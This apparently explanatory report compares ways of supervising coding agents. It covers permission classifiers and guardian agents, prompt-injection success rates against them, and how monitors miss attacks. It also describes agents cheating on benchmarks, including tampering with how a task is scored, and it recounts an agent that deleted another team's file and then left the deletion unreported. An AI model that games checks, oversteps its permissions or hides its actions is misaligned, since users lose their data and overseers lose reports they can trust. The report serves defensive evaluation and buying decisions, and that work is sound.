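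Gartner's guide lists vendors of guardian agents but doesn't evaluate how well their products work, as ai-era.pages.dev points out. The tests of approval checkers in coding agents are useful evidence because those checkers do much the same job as a protector. AmPermBench suggests that a supervising model will often make mistakes when it can't tell what the user authorised. An outside product that sees the agent's tool calls but not the user's messages could make more of these mistakes than auto mode. Buyers should ask which of these the product receives.

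A supervising model that reads the supplier's email can be misled by it, just as the assistant was. Anthropic's main protection is to keep such text away from auto mode's classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, in case they lead it to allow something dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

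The drawback is that the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job the agent looked up from one it invented. Codex's checker does read shortened tool results and can look up information itself, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*. This gives it more context but also exposes it to more hostile text.

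A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs doesn't show which design is better. Out of 720 injection attempts, 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's checker on, compared with 19.03% when the agent had full access. None succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode's classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI had also released a new version of its checker by the time Anthropic published the results.

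A supervisor can still miss attacks when hostile text is kept away from it. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that takes control of the agent has some chance of getting past the classifier too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

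A guardian agent with the power to block actions or change permissions is also a valuable target. Gartner recommends giving the agent its own identity, limiting its access and filtering what it reads. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI models are becoming harder to monitor in several ways, and that some of these changes came sooner than the AI Security Institute had expected.

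### Agents that break rules with no attacker present

Companies would need oversight even if nobody attacked their agents. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. The table shows a selection of the results. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

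| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with how a task is scored and crossing a boundary to finish it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. An injection filter would not have stopped the deletion, because no injected instruction was involved.

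The percentages don't predict how often a model will misbehave on a company's own tasks, but the differences are large enough to make the tracker worth consulting before choosing a model. User reports suggest that the problem also occurs outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which 43% involve overeagerness and 3.4% describe severe harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and people are more likely to post about an agent that deleted their files than one that did as they asked, so the collection can't show how common such behaviour is.

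Written rules make agents misbehave less often but don't stop them entirely. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and told them not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more often. A company that needs its agents to leave other teams' files alone should therefore withhold permission to delete those files, as well as putting the rule in the prompt.
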